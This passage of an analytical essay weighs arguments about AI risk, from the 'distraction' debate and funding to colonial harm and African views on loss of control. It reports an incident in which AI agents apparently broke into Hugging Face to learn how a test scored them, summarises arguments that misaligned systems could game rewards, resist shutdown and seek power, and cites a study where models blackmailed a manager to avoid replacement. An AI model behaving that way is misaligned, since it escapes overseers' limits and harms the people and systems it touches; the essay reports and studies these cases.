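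Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. If the distraction argument holds for individuals, people who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses tested, since when many are tested, a few will look true by chance. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence of a real effect.

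| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
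| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines increased people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce worry about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the second experiment, worry about present harms fell by 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, but the drop just missed statistical significance. It disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in a larger sample and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category.

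In the third experiment, people also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone who really pictured everyone on Earth dying should have given that the highest possible score, so the impact ratings may not mean much.

The experiments included no one in the Global South. Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. We therefore can't tell whether a Kenyan who has been denied a loan by an algorithm would be even harder to distract than an American, or whether she would hear so much less about local harms that a few foreign headlines about AI catastrophe would change her priorities.

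The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading five headlines. Years of such headlines might have a different effect, and critics like Birhane are mostly worried about regulators and investors, whom the experiments didn't study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions. Some people on the safety side claim more. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense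 of present ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want more public pressure on AI policy, report that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, someone who fears loss of control has a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

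### Where the money and the laws go

People can worry about both AI catastrophe and other AI problems, but money and research time spent on one can't be spent on the other. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the use of algorithms, reports in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that the American funder Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. OpenAI and a coalition backed by the British government also offer grants. AlgorithmWatch thinks this funding makes superintelligence look more urgent than democratic governance or corporate accountability.

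The figure shows that safety research has rich supporters. To show that it diverts money from work on present harms, we'd also need to know where the money would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy gives heavily to global health, so the alternative to an alignment grant might have been mosquito nets in Malawi rather than an audit of hiring software. Losing the nets would be serious for Malawi, but it isn't the loss Birhane describes. The $336 million is also only about 1.3 percent of the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023 alone. If work on present harms is short of money, the firms that cause those harms seem a better source of it than safety researchers.

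The limited evidence on funding doesn't show a shift away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding and that public interest in their work held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising. But funding for ethics might have grown faster without the competition. The review is also three years old, and it offers no evidence about a university in Lagos that has to study whatever foreign donors will pay for. Distraction could be a serious problem there even if no one has measured it.

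The legislative record is mixed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, but around the same time he signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues use these cases to show that lawmakers hadn't forgotten present harms. Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk in 2025, so Birhane is right that such laws exist. To show that they crowd out others, she would need to name an anti-discrimination bill that failed because legislators were focused on superintelligence.

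Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer with a limited budget might have to choose between cleaning biased text out of its training data and testing whether its model deceives people. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their version of the argument covers hype, the influence of technology executives, the firms' framing of the debate and the plans of politicians. It leaves out the two claims that matter most to critics of digital colonialism, one that talk of autonomous machines hides low-paid workers and the other about whose lives count as humanity's.

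### Do the firms gain from the warnings?

*The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, published in The New Republic, offers the most striking evidence for the sales pitch theory. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By September, according to Seymour, internal reports put the company's value at $965 billion.

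This shows that frightening statements don't scare investors away, but not that they attract them. A $30 billion deal takes more than 17 days to negotiate from scratch, so investors had probably decided to invest before they read the essay. Anthropic also sells a product that many companies pay for. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the general pattern, which is that ChatGPT's success made people both more eager to invest in AI and more afraid of it.

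If warnings of extinction were good for business, we'd expect more businesses to give them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have mostly played the danger down, and their companies have done very well. As Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg made a version of the distraction argument when he said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and expressed scepticism about speculative predictions. A regulator who followed his advice would have left Meta's most advanced models alone.

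Seymour is more convincing about how the warnings justify the race. He asks why anyone would build something they think has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and answers, "The risk is the justification". The firms say that if careful people like them hold back, reckless people will get there first. That argument helped launch OpenAI, and it makes the danger a reason to go faster. It's a bad argument when several firms make it about one another, because each speeds up the race it says it fears.

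Coxon's resignation is much harder to explain as a sales pitch. According to Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm*, he wanted regulation, or at least an agreement, to slow the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have slowed his own employer. NDTV reported in September 2026 that he gave up his shares in the company by leaving before they had vested.

The publicity isn't always welcome either. Seymour thinks OpenAI can't have been unhappy with the coverage of the Hugging Face incident, but Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the company because of the incident.

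### Hidden workers and missing people

Critics are partly right that talk of powerful machines hides the people behind them. A reader who pictures ChatGPT as a mind that taught itself won't wonder who labelled the descriptions of child abuse. But Gebru was talking about people who imagine that machines are sentient, and someone can fear losing control of AI without believing this, just as an engineer can fear losing control of a reactor.

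A warning about loss of control can even make the responsible people easier to identify. Coxon spoke of "the people building AI" and what they believe, and he complained about two companies that anyone can name. He said nothing about data labellers, and an equally accurate account of AI would include them. But leaving them out isn't the same as hiding them. If it were, critics who never mention shutdown would be hiding that issue.

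Gebru and Torres's claim about "humanity" is strongest as an objection to ranking harms by whether they threaten the species. It is wrong to treat a million deaths in the Sahel as minor because the species will survive, and some people who worry about extinction do seem to think this way. But the claim is no reason to dismiss the danger itself, since extinction would kill everyone in Mali along with everyone in California. People don't need to be longtermists to care about it, either. If people alive today had a 10 percent chance of dying within ten years, that would be reason enough for alarm, without considering future generations.

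The history of movements such as effective altruism and longtermism matters less than Gebru and Torres suggest. If the dream of AGI has roots in eugenics, that's a good reason to distrust AGI's promoters when they describe a better human being. But it isn't evidence about whether an AI system will obey a command to stop, which Norbert Wiener worried about in 1960, before either movement existed.

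Gebru and Torres also make an argument about safety that gets less attention than their acronym, TESCREAL. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because they know what it's for. Nobody can specify everything an AGI is supposed to do, so in their view nobody can properly test whether it is safe. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Someone who fears losing control of AI could support this proposal as it stands, and it would rule out most of what OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build.

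### Motive and truth

The sales pitch theory could be right about every executive in California, and AI could still escape human control. A company that sells flood insurance profits from fear of floods whether or not the river is rising. Seymour seems to see this, since he argues separately that models have no goals. Many people who repeat the theory discuss only the motive, as though it settled the question.

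Motive matters when we have only someone's word to go on. If Anthropic says its next model will be dangerously powerful and outsiders can't examine it, they should allow for what the company gains by saying so. They should make the same allowance for Clegg, and a smaller one for academics on either side, whose grants depend on which problems seem urgent. It also helps to look for people who gave something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Yoshua Bengio works at a university. Both may be wrong, but Anthropic's financial interests are unlikely to explain their views.

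Seymour's claims also differ in how much harm they would do if wrong. In Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his essay, he says that baseless threats divert both opposition and regulation. He would rather people talked about firms that use the prospect of automation to hold down wages, data centres that consume huge amounts of water and energy, and poorly protected systems that criminals can use for fraud and sabotage. Regulating these would be worthwhile even if he's mistaken about extinction. But if he's mistaken and regulators follow him in dismissing the danger, they will leave the most capable systems unregulated. He could stop dismissing the danger and still argue for almost everything else he wants.

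Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, keeps these questions apart. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he rejects the idea that AI will kill us all by 2030 and says that constant talk of it has made matters worse. But he defends Coxon against people who tried to smear him. Because Coxon had spent about three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic, Marcus considers him a good witness to what people there believe, though much less reliable on how the world might end.

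## Can colonial harm itself count as an existential risk?

Colonial harm can destroy a people's way of life for good, but most researchers wouldn't call it an existential risk, because they reserve that term for threats to humanity as a whole. Some critics want to change that definition. They say that AI is already causing catastrophes in the Global South, and that people who worry about a future superintelligence are focused on the wrong catastrophe.

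Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale make this case most fully in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an October 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute's series *A New AI Lexicon*. Singh was then a doctoral student in Edinburgh and Vale in Leiden. They claim that Southern populations face dangers from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in the literature on existential risk. They call the results "existentially adverse outcomes" and describe military, economic and environmental examples.

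### Weapons, call centres and waste

Singh and Vale argue that rich countries build autonomous weapons and use them mostly on people in poorer ones. They cite American and Israeli operations in the Middle East and Africa, and reports of civilian deaths since at least 2012. They also cite a United Nations panel that reported that weapons able to "fire, forget and find" had been sent against retreating forces in Libya.

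These examples involve very different amounts of human control. The American drones in the 2012 report had remote pilots who fired on orders, whereas the operator of a weapon that finds its own target after launch may be unable to call it back. Libya is therefore the case closest to what safety researchers worry about, but Singh and Vale don't pursue the connection. The Libyan weapon was also Turkish, and Turkey doesn't clearly belong to either the North or the South.

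The economic argument is that work Northern companies moved abroad for lower wages will disappear if software becomes cheaper than the workers there. Singh and Vale quote a Bloomberg report that companies used bots less than 10 percent of the time before the pandemic and almost 25 percent by early 2021, and that the figure could reach 35 percent by the end of that year. Singh and Vale predict that large parts of the population in places like the Philippines will lose their income, and that this will threaten their survival.

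Singh and Vale expect AI to increase mining and electronic waste. Southern countries supply many of the minerals and receive much of the waste, and their environmental agencies often have too little money to enforce the rules. Singh and Vale think the environmental damage could force people to migrate.

They borrow Karin Kuhlemann's distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks to explain why such dangers attract little interest. A sexy risk is sudden, easy to picture, tied to technology and within an obvious field of expertise. Unlike an asteroid, a slowly growing dump of old computers doesn't fit this description. This may well explain why people neglect the dump, but it doesn't show how dangerous the dump is.

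### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast about call centres was wrong for at least the first three years. The Philippine outsourcing industry's trade association counted about 1.4 million workers in 2021 and about 1.8 million in 2024. Bloomberg's figures couldn't have shown a fall in employment, because a company can let a bot answer the easy calls and still hire more people for the difficult ones.

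Those numbers predate AI agents that can handle a whole complaint, so the forecast may still come true. Young people in Manila might be affected first, since a company can stop hiring long before it dismisses its experienced staff.

Singh and Vale correctly predicted that armies would use more AI. Israel, for example, has used it to select targets in Gaza. They were less accurate about where this would happen, because Europe has become a testing ground too. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can home in on a target without a pilot. The prediction about waste is harder to check because records of discarded electronics don't usually separate AI servers from other computers.

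Even if all three forecasts came true, "equivalent magnitude" would be a very strong claim. If we count only people alive today, a disaster certain to kill a million people would cause about as many expected deaths as a 1-in-8,000 chance of killing everyone. Whether the two are comparable therefore depends on the probability of extinction, which Singh and Vale don't give. Someone who puts it at one in a million could reasonably agree with them, but someone who puts it at 10 percent could not.

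### One shock, two countries

Singh and Vale take their main idea from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, who complain that research on existential risk concentrates on spectacular events. Liu and colleagues propose a formula from the study of disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside threat, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the extent to which the two meet, here how many of those houses stand in the earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues treat risk as the product of these three quantities, though they don't put numbers on them. If any one is zero, there is no risk, and if vulnerability and exposure are high, a small hazard can do great damage.

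Suppose two countries each have 10 million workers, and new software makes half of all call-centre staff unnecessary. In the first country, 100,000 people work in call centres, so 50,000 lose their jobs. Unemployment insurance pays them 70 percent of their wages for a year, and most find other work before it runs out. In the second country, 400,000 people work in call centres, so 200,000 lose their jobs. This country has no unemployment insurance, and if each wage supported four people, 800,000 people have lost their main income.

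The hazard was the same in both countries. Four times as many workers lost their jobs in the second country because it was more exposed, and its greater vulnerability meant that those workers went hungry. Its government could have reduced the exposure by encouraging other industries, or the vulnerability by setting up an insurance fund, even without any influence over the American company that wrote the program.

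Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. A missing insurance fund would be a vulnerability by omission, while one that a government carelessly ran down would be a vulnerability by negligence. Singh and Vale say that post-colonial societies may lack safety nets and resilient institutions because of their history, so blaming the present government for an omission may miss much of the explanation.

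The framework is less helpful against a threat so large that no society could withstand it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable. A superintelligence that set out to kill everyone might be a similar threat. Good unemployment insurance wouldn't help the first country then, but limits on what AI systems can access might help both countries.

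Singh and Vale also use the formula for a different purpose. Liu and colleagues say they mostly accept Nick Bostrom's definition of the outcome to avoid, the end of humanity or of its potential. They object only that researchers have studied too few ways it could happen. For them, the ruin of the 800,000 people matters to existential risk only if it could help cause a disaster for everyone. Singh and Vale require only that a disaster threaten the survival of the people it strikes.

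### Bostrom's definition against Bostrom

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. His examples fit into a grid:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Car theft | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

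Bostrom's classification of risks already includes colonial harm. He lists genocide, which he says has annihilated several American Indian nations, and permanent enslavement as local terminal risks. He doesn't deny that a people's world can end, but he reserves the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal.

Some critics think Bostrom defined existential risk too narrowly. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that his scheme gives planetary-scale historical violence a lower rank as long as humanity survives it. It also quotes his remark that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples". The remark invites the objection, because one can think extinction would be worse than the Atlantic slave trade without calling the slave trade a ripple.

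Singh and Vale make a cleverer argument using one of Bostrom's own categories. He counts some futures without extinction as existential catastrophes, including "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale ask why this shouldn't include a future in which avoiding a hostile superintelligence, or even building a friendly one, causes ecological collapse and widespread misery in the South.

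Other philosophers also think extinction is too narrow a test. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys possible definitions and finds that one based on extinction alone leaves out some cases that interest researchers. One such case could be a future in which a few countries owned machines that did nearly all the work, while everyone else had nothing to sell and no way to demand a share. If that arrangement could never be undone, Singh and Vale would have good grounds for calling it existential.

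But "irremediably" excludes most of the harms they describe. A laid-off worker in Manila may find another job, and a government can clean up a dump. Their argument therefore holds for a permanent world order built on Southern poverty, and they would need to show that today's harms are leading to one.

They also say that Bostrom's idea of lost potential amounts to a lost chance to keep accumulating capital, because he imagines a mature humanity colonising other planets. This is unfair, because a society without private property could also want to settle Mars, and a person could mourn humanity's lost future for the music it would have made.

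### Whose world ends?

In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020), Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury ask whose world writers mean when they warn that the world is about to end. They studied books and articles on human extinction and global catastrophe, and concluded that the writers' real concern was "securing white futures" rather than the future in general. Mitchell and Chaudhury recommend Black and Indigenous visions of the future as alternatives.

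In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested protecting humanity by stocking underground refuges with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who could start again if civilisation collapsed. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he was "quite literally" proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire the refuges' occupants, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

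Hanson is right to reject the accusation of captivity. He had written that the residents would need enough discipline to wait peacefully, which describes a quality they should have, not confinement. But a milder version of Mitchell and Chaudhury's criticism would have been fair. In the passage, Hanson doesn't mention pay or consent, and he puts the foragers in the refuge "together with the tools they find useful". They are there for what they can do for humanity's recovery. He doesn't consider whether they would regard the loss of industrial society as the end of the world.

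Others say that colonised peoples have already lived through the end of their worlds. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, quoted in Political Theology Network's *The End of This World Portends the Birth of a New One*, argues that the lives some Indigenous peoples lead today would probably have looked like a dystopia to their ancestors. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a first-person essay from the climate justice movement, describes families who grew up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". New alarm about the apocalypse reminds them that nobody was alarmed when their own worlds were shattered.

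The destruction of a people, like extinction, cannot be reversed. If the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, the songs and the knowledge of local plants that existed only in that language are lost, and later prosperity will not bring them back. The survival of other people elsewhere does not undo the deaths either.

Yet colonial harm, unlike human extinction, leaves people who can respond to it, including Whyte himself. Where a people survives colonial rule, its members can demand land, compensation and schools in their own language, as Māori have done in New Zealand. Even where a people is wiped out, its neighbours can remember who did it and try to stop them from doing it again. After human extinction, nobody would be left to repay or to take responsibility. Putting both in one category hides this difference, which weakens the critics' case more than Bostrom's because the critics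 want repair.

The two kinds of catastrophe may still share causes. *The Ends of the World*, a Brazilian book first published in Portuguese in 2014, opens with the Yanomami leader Davi Kopenawa's remark that white people are not afraid of the falling sky, but that "one day they may fear that as much as we do". The book is about climate change, where his warning is easy to follow because clearing forest on Yanomami land releases carbon that affects everyone's weather.

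### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, describes how local harms from AI could become existential in the strict sense. In the usual scenario, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligence pursues the wrong goal, takes over one system after another and leaves people no chance to correct it. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions weaken societies over the years until one further shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

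She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Small countries must join an American or Chinese technological bloc or risk isolation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A world without the earlier damage might have repaired the power grids and recovered.

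The contrast with existing work is a little too sharp. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that Ord also allows for slow disasters, which he says occur at the point of no return. On that view, the decisive moment could pass years before the collapse, perhaps without anyone noticing.

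Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage becomes permanent. Global connections also helped distribute vaccines, though rich countries bought most of the early supply, which fits Singh and Vale's emphasis on unequal vulnerability.

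If the accumulative hypothesis is right, job losses in Manila could be an early part of an existential catastrophe, and people who study extinction would have a reason to prevent them. Singh and Vale might not be satisfied with that reason, because the workers would matter only because their ruin might contribute to a catastrophe for everyone else. Their losses would no longer count if economists showed that the damage would stay inside the Philippines.

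Her scenario also shows that a catastrophe caused by AI needn't involve loss of control. She gives some of the hacking networks a degree of independence, but much of the damage comes from criminals, governments and companies using AI for their own purposes. An AI system could also escape everyone's control inside one country's payment network and bankrupt the country without threatening humanity.

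### What a wider term would do

The phrase "existential risk" is attractive because powerful people have begun to pay attention to it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in her annual address to the European Parliament. Critics who have spent years trying to interest officials in electronic waste understandably want some of that attention.

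Officials listen when they hear "existential risk" because the phrase refers to something extraordinary. If it also covered unemployment in one industry, they would soon start asking which kind of existential risk a speaker meant, and the unemployed would get no more attention than before.

Mitchell and Chaudhury suggest another reason for caution. *Apocalypse from Below*, an article on the end of the world in political theory, places them among writers who fear that apocalyptic thinking about the climate leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies. A government that declared an existential emergency over AI could use the emergency to ban strikes at data centres. Singh and Vale want to use the language of catastrophe to protect the South, but they would have no say in how a government used it. The critics have not settled this, as other theorists discussed in the same article defend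 the apocalypse as an idea for the oppressed.

Widening the term "existential risk" to include colonial harm would also make it harder, though probably not impossible, to discuss AI systems that escape human control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil find that people who warn of existential risk from AI treat the technology as a potentially autonomous agent that could seize control of infrastructure or of humanity. Safety researchers could still call this "loss of control", unless critics also redefined that phrase to mean control by a foreign company.

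The confusion could affect how governments spend money. Suppose a government sets aside $10 million for existential risks from AI. One official spends it all on retraining call-centre workers and reports that the country has dealt with the problem, although nobody has checked whether the AI agent running the electricity grid will obey an order to stop. Another official spends it all on that test and does nothing for the workers. Both have followed their instructions. With separate budgets, the minister would at least see which problem she was not funding.

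Critics could demand that governments address local terminal risks without waiting until they have dealt with global ones. This would be a better demand than asking for colonial harm to be called existential, and it is compatible with Bostrom's grid, which ranks dangers by scope and intensity but doesn't require governments to deal with the global ones first. Genocide has had its own name since the 1940s and its own treaty since 1948, and nobody has to prove that a massacre threatens the species before invoking the treaty. The treaty covers only acts intended to destroy a group, so it won't help someone who loses her job to a chatbot. She needs severance pay and unemployment insurance, which a government can provide without deciding whether her case is existential.

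## Which scholars from the Global South treat loss of control as their own problem?

A small group of African researchers treat loss of control as a danger to their own countries while still objecting to dependence on foreign firms. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the case most fully in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They argue that Southern governments should try to influence how companies develop advanced AI, partly because a misaligned system could kill very many people.

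Cecil Abungu and Marie Victoire Iradukunda are the paper's two lead authors. Abungu is a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge and coordinates the ILINA Program, a Nairobi group that supports African research on AI safety. Iradukunda is a former ILINA research fellow who was studying law at Harvard. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper.

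### Six risks

Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people and can pursue long-term goals with little human help. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They describe six risks and, for each of the first five, a weakness that would make the damage worse in the Global South.

| Risk | How AI would cause it | Why the South is more vulnerable |
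|---|---|---|
| A harsher economy | Companies automate work they had moved abroad | Many countries compete by offering cheap labour |
| More damaging wars | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, new bioweapons | Frequent conflicts, with foreign powers supplying arms |
| Lasting dictatorship | AI agents watch, censor and threaten dissidents | Weak courts, regulators and civil society |
| Manipulation | Systems know their users well and seem like friends | High trust in technology, less schooling |
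| Cultural subordination | Training data and feedback carry Western values | Western culture already dominates |
| Mass death | A misaligned system pursues a harmful goal | None given |

The first five would fit easily into a book on digital colonialism. Singh and Vale had already warned that call-centre jobs would disappear, and Abungu and colleagues add that robots could also eliminate low-skilled factory jobs. A country might then lose both of the usual ways to sell its labour abroad.

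They also argue that, despite what some people think, armed groups in poor countries could get advanced weapons, because foreign powers could supply them. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are accused of supplying drones and other weapons in Sudan.

Their argument about manipulation relies on surveys in which people in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa report more trust in AI than people in the North do. Payal Arora would call this optimism, and she objects to writers who treat poor people as victims. Both readings could be right. A trader in São Paulo might get good advice from a chatbot for a year and therefore follow it when it misleads her.

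The third risk is hard to reconcile with the sixth. Abungu and colleagues think a dictator may prefer AI to human police because it is less likely to disobey him out of conscience or to overthrow him. As they acknowledge, this assumes that he can control it. A method that made AI reliably obedient would reduce the danger of AI that nobody can stop, but it would also give the dictator police that never refuse an order to shoot. Anyone who treats loss of control as their own problem therefore needs to ask who would control the AI if researchers solved it.

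Abungu and colleagues find another conflict in the way developers align AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kind of answers that human judges prefer, so the model can pick up the judges' cultural assumptions. They cite a study that found GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3 and attributed the change to this method. The same training could make a model safer by its developer's standards and more foreign to a user in Kano.

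They doubt that local developers could undo this with further training on local data, because they think it is very hard to change which answers a model treats as wrong. That seems too pessimistic. Researchers have undone the safety training of open-weight models with fairly little extra training. This is bad for safety, but it suggests that a Nigerian company could change such a model's answers about marriage.

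### How misaligned AI could cause mass death

The passage on mass death is the shortest of the six, and it follows the usual argument from safety research. Developers train a system by rewarding it for doing what they want. If they specify the reward badly, the system may earn it without doing what they meant. If they use human judges instead, the judges may approve of bad behaviour by mistake and teach the system to repeat it. Either way, the system can learn to pursue a goal nobody intended.

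A much more capable system with such a goal might avoid shutdown, get around attempts to change its reward, and gather resources and power. Abungu and colleagues suggest it could then alter the Earth's environment so computers run faster, or disempower people so they can't interfere. Very many people, perhaps everyone, could die.

They support the early steps better than the later ones. They cite an AI system that won a game by exploiting glitches, which shows that AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards but not that those systems seek power. They rely mainly on other writers, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, for the rest of their evidence. They say there is "a fair chance" of larger consequences but don't estimate it.

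The Hugging Face attack is a better example than the game, since OpenAI's agents apparently broke in to learn how the test scored them. It supports the claim that a system chasing a score can exceed the limits people have set, but it doesn't show a system gathering power to protect itself.

Abungu and colleagues could also have explained why this risk would be worse in the South. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had broken into a hospital network in Kigali instead, the hospital would have had to notice the intrusion, trace it to a company in San Francisco and persuade someone there to act. A hospital with few security specialists and no contact at the company would probably take longer, and more of its patients might die.

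### Injustice and descendants

Abungu and colleagues argue instead that mass death, though bad anywhere, would be especially unjust in the South if it came from technology that the North built and mostly benefits from. Unlike a farmer in Malawi, an engineer at OpenAI has at least taken a salary and could have refused the job.

The unfairness only roughly follows the border between North and South. A cleaner in Oakland, across the bay from OpenAI's offices, also gets little of the company's profit, although she can vote for the politicians who might regulate it. The argument also works best for disasters that kill some people and spare others. If everyone died, the farmer would lose no more than the engineer. The injustice would be that the engineer took the risk on the farmer's behalf, which raises the separate question of consent.

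They add that human extinction would go against the care for future generations found in the traditions of many ethnic communities in the South. They cite only a 1955 work by the anthropologist Isaac Schapera, for communities in southern Africa, which is weak support for a claim about several continents.

But this appeal gives people a reason to fear extinction that doesn't depend on longtermism or on the calculations that Gebru and Torres object to. A herder who keeps pasture for her grandchildren does so because she thinks she owes something to a family that will go on after her, not because she wants to maximise the number of people who will ever live.

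### What Abungu and colleagues want governments to do

They recommend that Southern governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI in particular. They also want its risks to get special attention in national and regional policies, and eventually in laws. Finally, they want like-minded countries to form coalitions that press the leading companies and Western governments to consider the effects of their AI on the South.

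They emphasise foreign companies so heavily because they expect domestic measures to have limited use. If a government blocks a foreign chatbot, people can still reach it through a virtual private network, and the data centres that run it may be in another country.

This underrates what a government can do at home. A student with a private network can talk to a chatbot, but someone at the electricity company would have to give an AI agent access before it could run the grid. Bengio and colleagues describe such access as one of the three conditions for loss of control. Withholding access won't stop an agent that breaks in, as happened at Hugging Face, so the country would still depend on what the developer does.

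Abungu and colleagues also say they knew of no Southern regulator that had investigated the use of AI in its society. They seem to have overlooked Brazil, whose data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. Meta stopped, and the authority lifted the order the next month, after the company promised changes.

Brazil has more than 200 million people, so Meta had good reason to cooperate. Rwanda could not expect the same treatment on its own, which strengthens the case for coalitions. But Abungu and colleagues don't explain what a coalition would do if the companies ignored it. It might threaten to buy from someone else, but a threat to switch from one frontier company to another would do little to make either safer.

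### An African agenda for AI safety

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) try to say what AI safety should mean for Africa as a whole. Samuel Segun, the first author, works at the Global Center on AI Governance, which Rachel Adams founded. The 25 authors also include Abungu and Scott Timcke. Timcke left AI escaping human control out of his 2026 list of African debates, but his co-authorship of this paper suggests that he wasn't rejecting the risk.

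They say that colonial states and "neo-colonial tech giants" have undermined the sovereignty of African peoples, so Africa has good reason to care about sovereignty in its technology. They also say that frontier models put everyone at risk, although not everyone will suffer equally. They see no need to choose between the two concerns.

They sort the risks into the three groups used in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Malicious use includes surveillance of opposition activists, deepfakes of the kind that worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray War, cybercrime, and abuse of women and girls online. Malfunctions include models that do badly outside the countries their data came from, and medical tools that stop working when the power fails. Systemic risks include the loss of entry-level jobs in Africa, which will soon supply a large share of the world's new workers.

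The international report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and bias. Segun and colleagues also discuss unreliability and bias as malfunctions, but they put "loss of control" in a heading under malicious use, after militarisation and abuse. They then discuss drones that kill civilians by accident, terrorists who might seize AI-enabled weapons from army bases, and the Wagner Group, a Russian military contractor that they say uses AI without oversight in Africa. These are serious dangers, but in most of them somebody controls the AI and uses it for their own purposes.

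They are much more specific about dependence. They give it its own heading and name companies and sums, such as Huawei's plan to spend $430 million on African data centres and a $1 billion project that Microsoft and its partner G42 announced for Kenya. They also recall a 2020 accusation that China spied on the African Union's headquarters through Huawei cameras, which China denies. Their abstract lists "data-colonial dependency" among Africa's distinctive risks but doesn't mention loss of control.

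Segun and colleagues cite evidence they could have used on loss of control, but they do so in a footnote on another subject. They doubt that today's language models can overcome the lack of African data and research infrastructure, and they cite Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" in support. In that study, models placed in a fictional company sometimes blackmailed a manager who was about to replace them. The study has nothing to do with African data, but a section on loss of control needs this kind of experiment.

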